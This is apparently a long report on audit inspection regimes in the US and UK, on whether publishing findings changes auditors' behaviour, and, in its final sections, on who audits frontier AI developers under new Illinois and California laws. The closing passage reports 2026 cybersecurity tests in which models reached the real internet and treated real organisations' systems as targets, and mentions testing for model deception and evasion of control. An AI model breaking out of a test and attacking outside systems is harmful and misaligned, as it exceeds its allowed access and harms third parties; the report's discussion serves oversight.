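Kramer admits that he is piling one speculation on another, but he finds it even more speculative to assume that four firms improved massively at the same time.

The 2025 results look less strange against a longer record. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives the Big Four's rate in 2020 as 12%. Kramer's trend line begins in 2022, when the rate was high, so a return to a low rate looks more surprising than it would on a longer chart. Single firms' rates have also changed this much before. PwC's fell from 30% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2020 (Compliance Week, *PCAOB 2021 inspection reports*), and EY's more than doubled, from 12 of 56 audits in 2021 to 25 of 54 in 2022 (Accounting Today, *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections*). Those swings may also have come partly from changes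 in how strict the PCAOB was.

The best evidence against Kramer's theory is a forecast EY made on 1 October 2025, months before the new Board members took office. Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reports that EY expected a deficiency rate below 10%, which would be at most six of the 64 inspected audits. The final report had three. So the Board could have removed a few findings in 2026, but it probably did not cause most of the fall from 18. The forecast does not rule out more lenient inspectors or a different choice of audits in 2025, since EY made it after the PCAOB's chair had resigned.

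EY told CFO Dive that it had considered its earlier rate unacceptable and had focused on improving it. In a statement quoted in *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, the firm called the turnaround the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. EY has an interest in this explanation, and the size of the investment is not evidence that it worked. The Center for Audit Quality, the industry body, also took the lower rates as a sign of meaningful progress, but it warned in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

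The PCAOB eventually published a staff report on the 2025 inspections in October 2026. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) says the report found continued improvement across a broad range of firms. Its publication addresses Kramer's complaint about the PCAOB's silence. The report cannot settle whether the PCAOB has become more lenient, because its figures come from the same inspections that may have become more lenient.

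Results from other countries offer a rough check on the American ones. The Canadian regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 34% of the audit files it inspected in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. In the UK, the Big Four's combined headline rate stayed at about 91% in the last two cycles. Neither country had a change close to the American fall from 20% to 8% in the latest year. This gives Kramer only weak support, because the Canadian figure includes small firms and the UK's Big Four had little room left to improve.

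The evidence suggests that a good part of the American improvement is real, but it does not settle whether softer inspections account for the rest. Kramer has shown that the dates need an explanation, but not that the Board removed any finding.

### Nobody outside can check the inspectors

The dispute is hard to resolve because American firms contest findings in private. Audit committees can ask their auditors about contested findings, but they don't have to make the answers public. Kramer thinks Congress could demand answers in a public hearing. He argues that the confidentiality rule has an exception for public proceedings and that Congress probably didn't mean to bar itself from getting the information, although no court has decided the question. More simply, the PCAOB could publish each year how many findings its staff proposed and how many the Board dropped. If the figures showed that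 the Board dropped hardly any in 2026, Kramer's main suspicion would disappear. It is unclear whether the law allows the PCAOB to publish even these totals.

The UK has the same weakness, although nobody has made a similar accusation against the FRC. If its inspectors gradually became more willing to call a weakness an "other finding" instead of a key finding, headline rates would rise, and outsiders could not distinguish this from better auditing. The FRC could test for it by having current inspectors regrade some files from 2021/22 without seeing the original grades. If they graded the files more generously than the original inspectors had, part of the Big Four's improvement would be due to more lenient grading.

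Another approach is to compare inspection results with signs of audit quality that do not depend on inspectors, such as restatements, when a company has to correct accounts that its auditor had approved. If inspections identify bad audits, companies whose audits got poor results should restate more often. To test this properly, researchers need to know which company got which result. Both regulators keep that confidential, so researchers can only do this work with the regulator's cooperation. They could compare audit firms instead, but there are too few large firms for a convincing answer.

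Restatements would also be slow and incomplete evidence, because they often come years after the audit and many bad audits never lead to one. But if the Big Four's clients eventually have to correct unusually many of the accounts that inspectors covered in 2025, Kramer's suspicion in the American dispute will look much stronger.

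## Does publishing inspection findings change how auditors and their clients behave?

Publishing inspection findings seems to change behaviour at small audit firms and among investors who can tell which company a finding concerns. The evidence for the largest firms is much weaker. It is also hard to interpret because inspection and publication are part of the same process, so researchers can't easily tell which one caused a firm to improve.

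### Why inspection and publication are hard to separate

Suppose the regulator publishes its finding about Firm X's missing share records, and a year later the firm has software that keeps them. The publicity may have pushed the firm to act, but the firm might have bought the software anyway because it knew the inspectors would come back to check.

To separate the effect of publication from the effect of inspection, a researcher would need some firms that a regulator had inspected without publishing anything. The US has no such group because the PCAOB must by law publish a report on every inspection. It issues more than 150 a year, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A regulator could create such a group by publishing a randomly chosen half of its reports, but none of the researchers discussed here had one to study. They also lack data on individual audits, as Aobdia points out, because the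 PCAOB withholds the companies' names.

Inspection can change behaviour without any publicity. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, studied the largest firms' reviews of their own American audits. Partners could predict when they would be reviewed and which of their audits the reviewers would pick, and their teams concentrated their effort on that audit. Teams also changed how much work they did once they knew the result. Inspections by the regulator sometimes lead directly to companies correcting their accounts. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, cite a study of 316 PCAOB reports on small firms, in which 22 reports disclosed that a company had restated its accounts as a result of the inspection.

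Publication could add to this in three ways. Clients could leave firms with poor results and hire firms with better ones. Firms could work harder to avoid a bad report, even if no client would have left. Other firms could read about Firm X's missing share records and check their own.

### Do clients leave criticised firms?

Lennox and Pittman tested whether clients respond to PCAOB reports. For 545 reports issued up to the end of 2007, they counted how many listed clients each firm gained and lost in the following twelve months. They excluded auditor resignations because they wanted to know what clients thought.

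They did the same for 1,982 reports from peer review, the older American system in which each audit firm chose a reviewer, usually another audit firm, every three years. The reviewer's report went online. Unlike a PCAOB report, it disclosed weaknesses in the firm's quality system and gave an overall opinion, which was unmodified (a pass), modified or adverse. The table shows the share of firms with a net gain or loss of clients.

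| Report | Number of reports | Gained clients | Lost clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, no weaknesses | 248 | 21% | 11% |
| PCAOB, one weakness | 148 | 20% | 12% |
| PCAOB, several weaknesses | 149 | 32% | 34% |
| Peer review, pass with no weaknesses | 1,018 | 17% | 8% |
| Peer review, pass with weaknesses | 900 | 18% | 15% |
| Peer review, modified or adverse | 64 | 6% | 27% |

Firms with several weaknesses in their PCAOB reports were more likely both to gain and to lose clients, probably because they were bigger. The PCAOB inspects more audits at bigger firms and so finds more weaknesses. After allowing for size and earlier client gains and losses, Lennox and Pittman found that the number of weaknesses had no statistically significant effect on client numbers. The result was the same when they counted only severe weaknesses, when they excluded the 86 firms that had disputed their findings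 in the report, and when they measured client changes from the end of the inspection in case the findings had leaked.

Clients did respond to peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman attribute the difference to the PCAOB leaving both an overall rating and faults in the quality system out of its public reports. In the peer reviews, faults in the quality system had nearly twice as much effect on client numbers as faults in individual audits, and more in some versions of the test.

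The finding that PCAOB reports don't lead audit firms to gain or lose clients is uncertain, because the data may have been too coarse to detect a modest effect. About half of the 545 reports concerned firms with three or fewer listed clients, and most such firms neither gain nor lose a client in a given year, regardless of their report. Only ten reports concerned the Big Four. All the main estimates also pointed in the expected direction, with more weaknesses associated with fewer clients. The peer review result depends heavily on 64 bad opinions.

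Clients may not have been right to trust peer reviews more, either. Lennox and Pittman cite one study that found companies' earnings quality was linked to the accounting errors in PCAOB reports but not to peer reviews. But another study, using an insurer's confidential data, found that firms with poor peer reviews tended to overwork their staff and take on risky clients.

In a Bocconi University thesis essay, Mert and Angela Pettinicchio reached a different conclusion from Lennox and Pittman's. They estimated how much weight companies put on inspection results by looking at which auditor each company chose, whereas Lennox and Pittman had only totals for each audit firm. They found that companies preferred firms with better results. But companies might have preferred these firms for their general reputation, which tends to accompany good inspection results.

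### Inspected firms outside the United States

*Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) uses a better comparison group. The PCAOB inspects audit firms outside the US that have SEC-registered clients, but not their local competitors. The paper found that the inspected firms' market share grew by 4% to 6% after the PCAOB published its reports. These are relative increases, so a firm with 12% of its country's market would rise to roughly 12.6%.

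Firms with many deficiencies gained significantly less market share. According to Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share*, which describes an earlier version of the study, heavily criticised firms gained none. So the content of the reports seems to matter, but the main penalty for a bad one was missing out on growth, and even firms with bad reports benefited from being supervised by a regulator.

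The main weakness is that the inspected firms weren't a random selection. Firms that audit American-registered companies may have been growing faster than their local rivals for other reasons, such as their international networks. The gains came after publication, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### The smallest firms and the largest

The effects look strongest at the smallest firms. Brian Daugherty of the University of Wisconsin told Compliance Week that after a negative report, firms with a single listed client tend either to lose it, usually to another small firm without a published negative finding, or to stop auditing listed companies.

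*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms were of lower quality than those that stayed, judging by their inspection reports, peer reviews and compliance with PCAOB rules. Their former clients then moved to stricter auditors, who were more likely to warn that a company might not survive.

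Publication doesn't explain all of these departures. Lennox and Pittman cite research on 47 small firms that stopped auditing listed companies in 2002 and 2003, mainly to avoid the PCAOB's scrutiny. The PCAOB had not yet published any inspection reports.

*The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets*, by Bourveau, Fluharty-Jaidee and colleagues, found that clients of the Big Four and the next two largest firms became less likely to change auditor between 2003 and 2023, while switching stayed high among clients of smaller firms. If few clients of big firms ever switch, a big firm is unlikely to lose many clients over a poor inspection report.

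Clients also weigh inspection records against other considerations. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) had participants make a series of choices between potential auditors, trading one advantage against another each time. Inspection record, experience and quality controls were among the features that counted for less. Interviews with audit committee members supported this. Hypothetical choices may differ from real ones, but people usually exaggerate their attention to quality in such exercises.

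### What happens after the PCAOB publishes a Part II criticism

Part II criticisms should be the best test of whether publication changes behaviour, because the PCAOB publishes them only when a firm has not dealt with them within twelve months. Researchers can compare firms whose criticisms became public with firms whose criticisms stayed private and firms that had none.

*Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* covers 158 Part II reports published between 2004 and 2012. Among firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years, the number of published faults affected whether they gave up the PCAOB registration needed to audit listed companies in the US. Most auditor dismissals and resignations happened within a year of publication, and firms that later gave up their registration were more likely to lose clients this way. The paper concludes that publication motivates better auditing.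 Weak firms leaving may well raise average quality, but that is different from firms improving their work. Firms that ignore a criticism for a year may also be leaving for other reasons, such as a retiring owner.

Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018) re-examined whether publication gives clients new information, by comparing changes in criticised firms' market share before and after publication with changes at other firms. They concluded that clients already seem to know about the criticisms, and whether the firm can fix them, before the PCAOB publishes them. This is plausible, since the law lets firms tell their clients' audit committees about confidential findings. If so, the people who choose auditors learn little from publication, while ordinary shareholders, who have no private access to the firm, learn of the problem years later.

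The secrecy may still have worked as an incentive. To find out, researchers would need to know how many criticisms firms fixed to keep them private, and only the PCAOB has that information.

### Investors react when they can identify the company

Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues, in *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, come closest to isolating the effect of publication. They compared the share prices of companies that readers could link to a particular inspection result, because the audit firm had very few listed clients, with those of companies that readers could not.

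The identifiable companies' shares did better than expected after a clean report and worse than expected after one with deficiencies. The other companies' share prices did not react. Inspectors had examined audits in both groups of companies, so inspection alone can't explain the difference. The reaction was stronger when the report was more timely.

The paper is preliminary, and companies with tiny audit firms are unlike most of the stock market. Investors in a large bank, which dozens of analysts follow, might react less. The results still matter for the British dispute over individual grades, because they suggest that the FRC was right to expect some share prices to fall if it published poor grades, and that companies with good audits would benefit. A fall is harmful only if investors are wrong to mark the company down. Researchers could check this by seeing whether prices recover or whether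 the companies later have to correct their accounts.

Listed companies usually sell new shares at a discount, which makes raising money more expensive. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found larger discounts at companies whose small audit firm had received a poor PCAOB report. The link was stronger for companies that few analysts follow and for those with weak financial controls. But badly run companies may both choose cheap auditors and have trouble selling shares, in which case the inspection report would not be the cause of the larger discounts.

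In *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?*, Chen and Conaway studied the foreign firms that audit parts of American multinationals. Investors reacted badly when a country refused to let the PCAOB inspect these firms, and well when it later agreed. They also reacted well to clean inspection reports and badly when a firm failed to fix faults in its quality system. Investors therefore appear to value access for inspectors as well as the findings.

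*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements once those companies came under the PCAOB regime. The regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year-end, which allows a good comparison. But the result reflects the whole regime, including new rules, inspections and published reports, so it doesn't show how much publication contributed.

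### BDO's poor results and its growing client list

BDO is the obvious British test of whether publication changes behaviour, because its published results have been poor for years. Seven of the eight BDO audits that the FRC inspected in 2018/19 received one of the two better grades. In 2020/21, four of nine did, according to the FRC's *BDO LLP Audit Quality Inspection and Supervision Report 2023* (2023). The FRC called the 2021/22 results unacceptable and said the firm had been too slow to strengthen its quality system as it grew.

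BDO made large changes in response. Between the start of 2022 and mid-2023, it added 400 audit staff and hired 18 audit partners from outside the firm. By mid-2023 it had also spent a further £8 million on its central audit quality team and expanded its team of technology specialists from 153 to 213 people. It set up a centre for improving audits of revenue, tied partners' rewards more clearly to audit quality, and reviewed its client list centrally to decide which audits to give up.

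The published criticism might have prompted all this, but so might the FRC's private pressure, which BDO had to respond to whether or not the press covered the findings. The FRC kept the number of BDO inspections high, required the firm to check for recurring problems while audits were in progress, and made it show that partners were spending enough time on their audits.

The investment did not improve the headline rate, which fell in 2023/24 and has been 50% since. The early results were weak evidence about its effect, because the audits inspected in 2022/23 covered financial years that ended between December 2020 and March 2022, before most of the changes. That delay no longer explains the results of the 2022 plan, since the latest inspections covered financial years ending in 2024 and 2025. In July 2025 the FRC told the firm to "urgently and robustly reassess how to improve its audit quality",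 according to Accountancy Age's *BDO flagged by FRC over audit quality concerns*. The FRC's *BDO LLP Audit Quality Inspection and Supervision 2025* (2025) noted that a new leadership team had renewed the firm's commitment to audit quality, but that much remained to be done.

BDO's clients did not leave in large numbers. The number of FTSE 250 companies among the BDO audits open to FRC inspection rose from 15 in 2021/22 to 25 in 2023/24. By February 2026 BDO ranked second by number of UK-listed audit clients, up from sixth in 2005, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Halve UK Clients Across 20 Years* (2026). KPMG lost clients despite far better inspection results. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG UK Loses Over Half of Audit Clients Over Five Years* (2025) ranked it sixth, behind BDO and PKF Littlejohn.

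These figures don't mean that companies prefer bad audits. The Big Four have been shedding smaller clients to concentrate on the largest and most profitable ones, and the number of listed companies fell by more than 300 between 2020 and 2025. A small listed company that the Big Four don't want has to choose among the remaining firms, many of which also have poor results. BDO's grades may have deterred some companies, and it might have grown faster without them. But its record evidently wasn't a serious obstacle, as it should have been if published results had a strong effect on British clients.

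### How people in Britain use the published results

The FRC (2026) presents its annual review as a tool that helps investors and audit committees make better decisions, but offers no evidence that they use it this way. In its August 2025 discussion paper, the FRC (2025) reported that audit firms found the reports on individual firms useful and asked whether anyone else did, even though it had been publishing them for more than a decade.

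According to the FRC, users asked during the consultation for clearer indicators of quality and for comparisons between firms. That doesn't prove they would act on this information, but it's hard for them to do so if the regulator doesn't provide it.

Shareholder groups use the results in public debate. *Written evidence submitted by UK Shareholders Association and ShareSoc* told a parliamentary committee that at least 75% of audits provide the quality that private shareholders want, citing the FRC's results among others. The FRC warns against extrapolating from its results in this way. The groups may be right, but their argument shows how easily people can turn a headline rate into a claim about every audit in the country.

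### Two changes in what regulators publish

Changes in publication rules offer another way to look for an effect. The US made a big change when the PCAOB took over the inspection of listed companies' audits from peer reviewers. The peer review programme continued after 2003 but no longer covered those audits. Clients still reacted to bad peer review opinions, but the effect on client numbers was only about a fifth of its earlier size. Lennox and Pittman argue that the public therefore knew less about audit firms under the new regime, although the new inspectors were more independent. Their argument depends on their finding that clients ignored PCAOB reports, so the doubts about that finding apply here too.

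The FRC used to sort firms that audit PIEs into three tiers to decide how closely to supervise each one and where to send its own staff. Outsiders read the tiers as a league table. The FRC says this had an unintended effect on the market, so it decided to stop using the labels in public.

The FRC itself reported that the public tier labels influenced which auditors companies hired, but it gave no figures, so we don't know how many companies avoided a firm because of its tier. The labels described a firm's importance to the market, not the quality of its audits, so they may have steered companies for no good reason. A label based on quality could influence hiring for a better reason, and the FRC's discussion paper asked whether people would find red, amber or green ratings of firms' quality systems valuable. The FRC's July 2026 review still groups firms by their importance to the market, so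 anyone can rebuild the tiers from it.

### The costs of publicity

Audit firms told the FRC that they accept public reporting but worry about their reputations and about journalists misreading the results. This worry is modest evidence that publication matters to them, since firms that expected no consequences would have little reason to mind.

Fear of inspectors can lead audit teams to fill the file with documents that protect the auditor without improving the audit. Aobdia and Petacchi's study partly supports this concern. It found that the extra work prompted by a firm's internal reviews improved clients' reporting when the reviews were effective, but was probably mostly excessive documentation when they were not. These reviews were private, so the waste can arise without any publicity. Publishing results may add to it, but using inspectors who can tell evidence from padding seems a better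 remedy than withholding the results.

**Avoiding risky clients.** After its bad results, BDO tightened its rules on which clients to accept and gave up some audits. An overstretched firm ought to do this, but the companies it drops have to find another auditor, and the public is worse off if the new one is worse. In the US, the clients of small firms that left the market got better auditors. In Britain, though, only 36 firms audit PIEs, so a company that several of them have turned down may have little choice. Regulators could reduce the incentive to avoid difficult clients by publishing results for higher-risk and lower-risk audits separately.

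Firms have more reason to fight a finding if the public will read it. Auditors interviewed in research cited by *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* thought that adverse findings reflected differences in professional judgment rather than audit failures. Some of them were probably right, and a regulator that expects a challenge has to write its findings more carefully. But disputes take time, and Lennox and Pittman found that the typical PCAOB report already appeared about eight months after the inspection ended.

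Under peer review, firms could legally choose a gentler reviewer. Of 26 firms whose last opinion was modified or adverse, 18 had a new reviewer the next time, compared with about a third of the others. Once PCAOB inspections began, the firms with the worst peer reviews were the most likely to leave the programme. A firm can't choose its PCAOB or FRC inspectors, so this problem comes from publishing results while letting firms pick their own reviewers. Keeping reviews private would give firms less reason to switch reviewers, but clients would not see the results.

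**Less candour.** Inspectors learn a lot from conversations, especially about a firm's culture, and a firm may say less if it expects its answers to be published. None of the studies discussed here measured this. BDO described its dealings with its FRC supervisors as helpful and constructive in the same 2023 report that criticised it, but a firm is unlikely to criticise its regulator there. The risk is probably greater for quality systems than for individual audits. Inspectors can read an audit file, but they may hear about a badly handled whistleblowing report only if someone tells them. Regulators can reduce the risk by publishing faults in the system without naming who described them.

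### What remains untested

No study described here separates the effect of publication from that of inspection at the largest audit firms, which audit most of the stock market by value. Acito and colleagues separated the two for the smallest audit firms, but only measured the effect on share prices. Price changes should give companies a reason to demand better audits, but nobody has shown that the audits then improve.

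Learning by other firms is the least studied of the three routes. The FRC encourages firms of all sizes to learn from the good practice it describes. If they do, faults it publicises at one firm should become rarer at the others a year or two later. The FRC could check this from its own records. BDO's experience isn't encouraging, since the faults the FRC publicised in 2022, such as weak testing of revenue and journals, turned up again in BDO's audits the next year.

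The FRC could soon test whether publishing findings changes firms' behaviour. It is considering publishing a separate appendix for each of the twelve largest firms in 2027, instead of only the largest six. It could start with three of the six additional firms, chosen at random, and compare them with the other three for a year. It inspects only about eight audits a year across all six, far too few to detect a change in grades, but it could compare how quickly the two groups carry out their action plans, how many findings they dispute and how many clients they win or lose. With only six firms, even these comparisons would reveal only large effects.

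## Who audits frontier AI developers, and who checks those auditors?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, let outside organisations test their models, mostly by choice. Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits from 2028, and California has passed two laws about the auditors. None of these three laws requires a regulator to read auditors' files regularly, as the FRC and the PCAOB do.

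### The organisations that test frontier models

Governments, non-profits and businesses all do this work. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government. METR, a non-profit that relies mainly on donations, measures what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive the people who build and use them. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, tests how well models could carry out and withstand cyberattacks.

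Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, while Irregular's clients pay for its tests. ComplexDiscovery reports that those clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that investors put $80 million into Irregular in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Irregular has said it earns millions of dollars a year. A firm with a few very large customers has more to lose by offending one of them than Deloitte or KPMG does.

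Developers largely decide how much a tester can see. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular's help in 2026, the models worked without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, because the aim was to measure what the underlying models could do. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) also discusses a review by METR, which would get every transcript (the record of what a model wrote and did in a test) and could put its own prompts to the models. This is generous access, but Anthropic offered it after something had gone wrong, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could offer less.

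These organisations mostly test models, whereas the new American laws mainly concern checking whether a developer does what the law and its own safety policies require. One organisation could do both, but it would need people who can bring out a model's dangerous abilities as well as people who can find out, for example, whether those who approved a release had read the test results.

### Illinois: an audit every year from 2028

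Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Its audit rule covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious harmful conduct without human oversight, or a model evading control.

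Each company must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, but does not have to say whether the company's models are safe.

An AI developer writes the framework it is audited against, whereas Company Y's directors prepare its accounts under rules that other people wrote. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the response to incidents, but mostly leaves the developer to decide what to promise on each. A developer that promises little can pass its audit more easily than one that promises a lot. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which partly remedies this because it could reveal weak controls even at a developer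 that had kept its modest promises.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which must not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The act does not expressly prevent an auditor from checking a framework it helped to write. The ban on financial interests does not seem to cover an investment fund that owns shares in both the auditor and the developer, because neither company would then own part of the other. The act has no equivalent of the UK's rules on tendering and rotation, and it does not give the choice of auditor to a body like an audit committee.

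Auditors will have a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may insist that they read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are understandable, but they could leave the auditor with so few records that an inspector might struggle to check a year later whether the auditor had read the right test results.

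Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report has to name the people who did the audit, describe their methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

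The Illinois authorities appear to have little more information than the public. They can ask for the auditor's report, but the developer may redact that copy too. The act gives the state no power to demand the auditor's working papers, though it exempts them from freedom of information requests if the state ever holds them. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

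Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act originally included a similar requirement, but the NYU Stern center says legislators quietly removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. California's law requires developers to publish a framework but not to have it audited. Illinois will let a developer comply with a designated federal law instead of the state's if the federal law requires audits that are at least as strict.

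### California: a register of auditors and a voluntary badge

Two bills about AI auditors became law in California on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law, according to the bill's text as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

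To register, an auditor gives the agency its name, its certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words, the standards it applies, and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The law does not require the agency to check whether the auditor is competent, and the agency publishes the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on conduct are stricter. Auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. They must keep the documents that support their conclusions for at least ten years. Each report must state the limits of the audit, including anything the auditor could not access. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law does not require either to publish it.

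An early version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the developer days after finishing a favourable report.

The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint, and can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. The law protects the auditor's employees from retaliation if they report misconduct. This protection matters when enforcement depends on complaints, because the public never sees the audit file and developers have little reason to complain about a lenient auditor. Licensed accountants can largely follow their own profession's rules instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

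The other law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme. According to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of factors such as conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and false statements in audit reports.

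Developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. The main incentive to do so is that an audit under an approved standard counts as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues the developer for harm. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a flexible framework and the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. Flexibility may help while methods are immature, but a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to commission an audit.

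### Three questions about each law

The table shows who approves the auditor under each law, who inspects its work and what the public learns about it. The first row gives the UK's arrangements for PIE audits as a comparison.

| Rule | Who approves the auditor? | Who inspects its work? | What is public about the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK audits of PIEs | The FRC, through registration | The FRC, regularly | Inspection results and the main faults in quality systems for the largest firms |
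| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer chooses, subject to conditions | No inspection in the act | Staff, methods and conflicts of interest, in the redacted audit report |
| California AB 1405 | The agency registers it without endorsing it | The agency, but only after a complaint | Registration details; no duty to publish complaints or findings |
| California SB 813 | The agency designates it against published criteria | No routine inspection in the act; the agency can suspend a designation | The criteria; the auditor's annual report goes to the agency and the Legislature |
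| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required |

Besides these laws, there are voluntary promises and official plans, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for an external auditor, some developers' pledges to host embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company), and the UK government's plans for AI assurance. The table covers only the American state laws because their wording is fixed and courts can enforce some of the duties they impose.

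The public will know a fair amount about who the auditors are and how they say they work, but little about how well they audit. A reader of an Illinois audit report in 2028 will be in much the same position as a shareholder reading a clean audit opinion, but without a regulator like the FRC to check a sample of the audit files.

SB 813 is the most promising place to add such checks, because the agency has yet to write its procedures. When deciding on suspensions, the agency must consider, among other grounds, whether documentation is inadequate, and it could hardly judge this without seeing files. It could ask to read a few each year, though it is unclear whether it will have the staff.

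### What an AI audit file would contain

Suppose an imaginary AI developer, Developer Z, promises in its framework to test every new model's ability to help with cyberattacks. If a model scores above a set threshold, Developer Z will add safeguards before releasing it. An auditor checking whether the company kept this promise for one model would need a file containing at least:

- the framework as it stood when Developer Z released the model
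- evidence of which version of the model the company tested and which version it released
- the test results, with enough transcripts to show that the testers made a serious attempt to bring out the model's abilities
- evidence that the safeguards were working on the day of release
- records of who approved the release and what they knew at the time
- the auditor's reasoning wherever the evidence was unclear
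- a list of anything the auditor asked for and did not get

An inspector reading this file would ask much the same questions as an FRC inspector. If the auditor copied Developer Z's statement that the safeguards were working and did not test them, it made the same mistake as the café chain's audit team, which took the bank balance from the company's own records. If Developer Z kept training the model after the test, the score is for a different model, and a careful auditor should have noticed.

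California requires a registered auditor to keep the documents that support its conclusions for ten years, whereas Illinois lets the developer stop its auditor from copying or keeping materials. The two rules may seldom apply to the same audit, since California's register seems to be about compliance with California law, but an auditor working in both states will need different record-keeping practices for each. In Illinois, the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and five years after that, but it has no matching duty to keep the evidence the auditor relied on. Keeping a sealed copy of the audit file on the developer's premises, where an inspector could read it, would protect the developer's secrets while still allowing the audit to be checked.

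### How an AI audit differs from a financial audit

Financial auditors work to detailed standards. Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but in American accountancy that phrase refers to rules for auditing accounts, which don't explain how to judge whether a test of a model was hard enough. California's register requires "widely recognized industry standards" only to the extent that appropriate ones exist. An inspector can fairly criticise an auditor for ignoring a standard, but without one, the criticism may be only one expert disagreeing with another. American auditors argue that PCAOB findings punish reasonable differences in judgment, and that argument would be much stronger where there was no standard to apply.

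There are also very few clients, because not many companies exceed both Illinois thresholds. An AI auditor might have three clients, or only one. Publishing its results would therefore often reveal the verdict on a single audit, as it would at the smallest audit firms, and this is one of the main difficulties in deciding which findings to publish. Having so few clients also makes it hard to learn much from an auditor's record. Even 14 inspected audits left a wide margin of uncertainty around BDO's headline rate, and an AI auditor may not do 14 audits in a decade.

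Company accounts cover a year that has ended, while AI developers release new models and modify old ones throughout the year. Illinois requires a new public report with each new or substantially modified model but only one audit a year, so parts of an audit report may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. Replacing models can also make it harder to inspect the auditor. FRC inspectors can read a bank confirmation from 2024 and see exactly what the audit team saw, but an inspector may be unable to repeat a test on a model that the developer has retired, and Illinois doesn't require developers to keep old models.

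A company's audit file contains commercial secrets, such as its sales forecasts. An AI auditor's file might describe how to get past a model's safeguards or how a model found a weakness in someone's computer system, and publishing it could help an attacker. This is a good reason for redaction, but it applies to some parts of a file much more than others. For example, an attacker would gain nothing from learning that an auditor failed to check which version of a model it was testing.

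Finally, an AI auditor's tests can themselves cause harm. If a financial auditor checks a company's stock count badly, shareholders get a poor audit, but the check does not harm other businesses. Some tests of AI models ask a capable system to break into computers, and if the tester has not isolated the test properly, the system may break into other people's computers.

### The 2026 tests that reached real systems

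This happened in 2026, in test environments that Irregular ran. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find secret information hidden on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet, and some treated real organisations' systems as part of the exercise.

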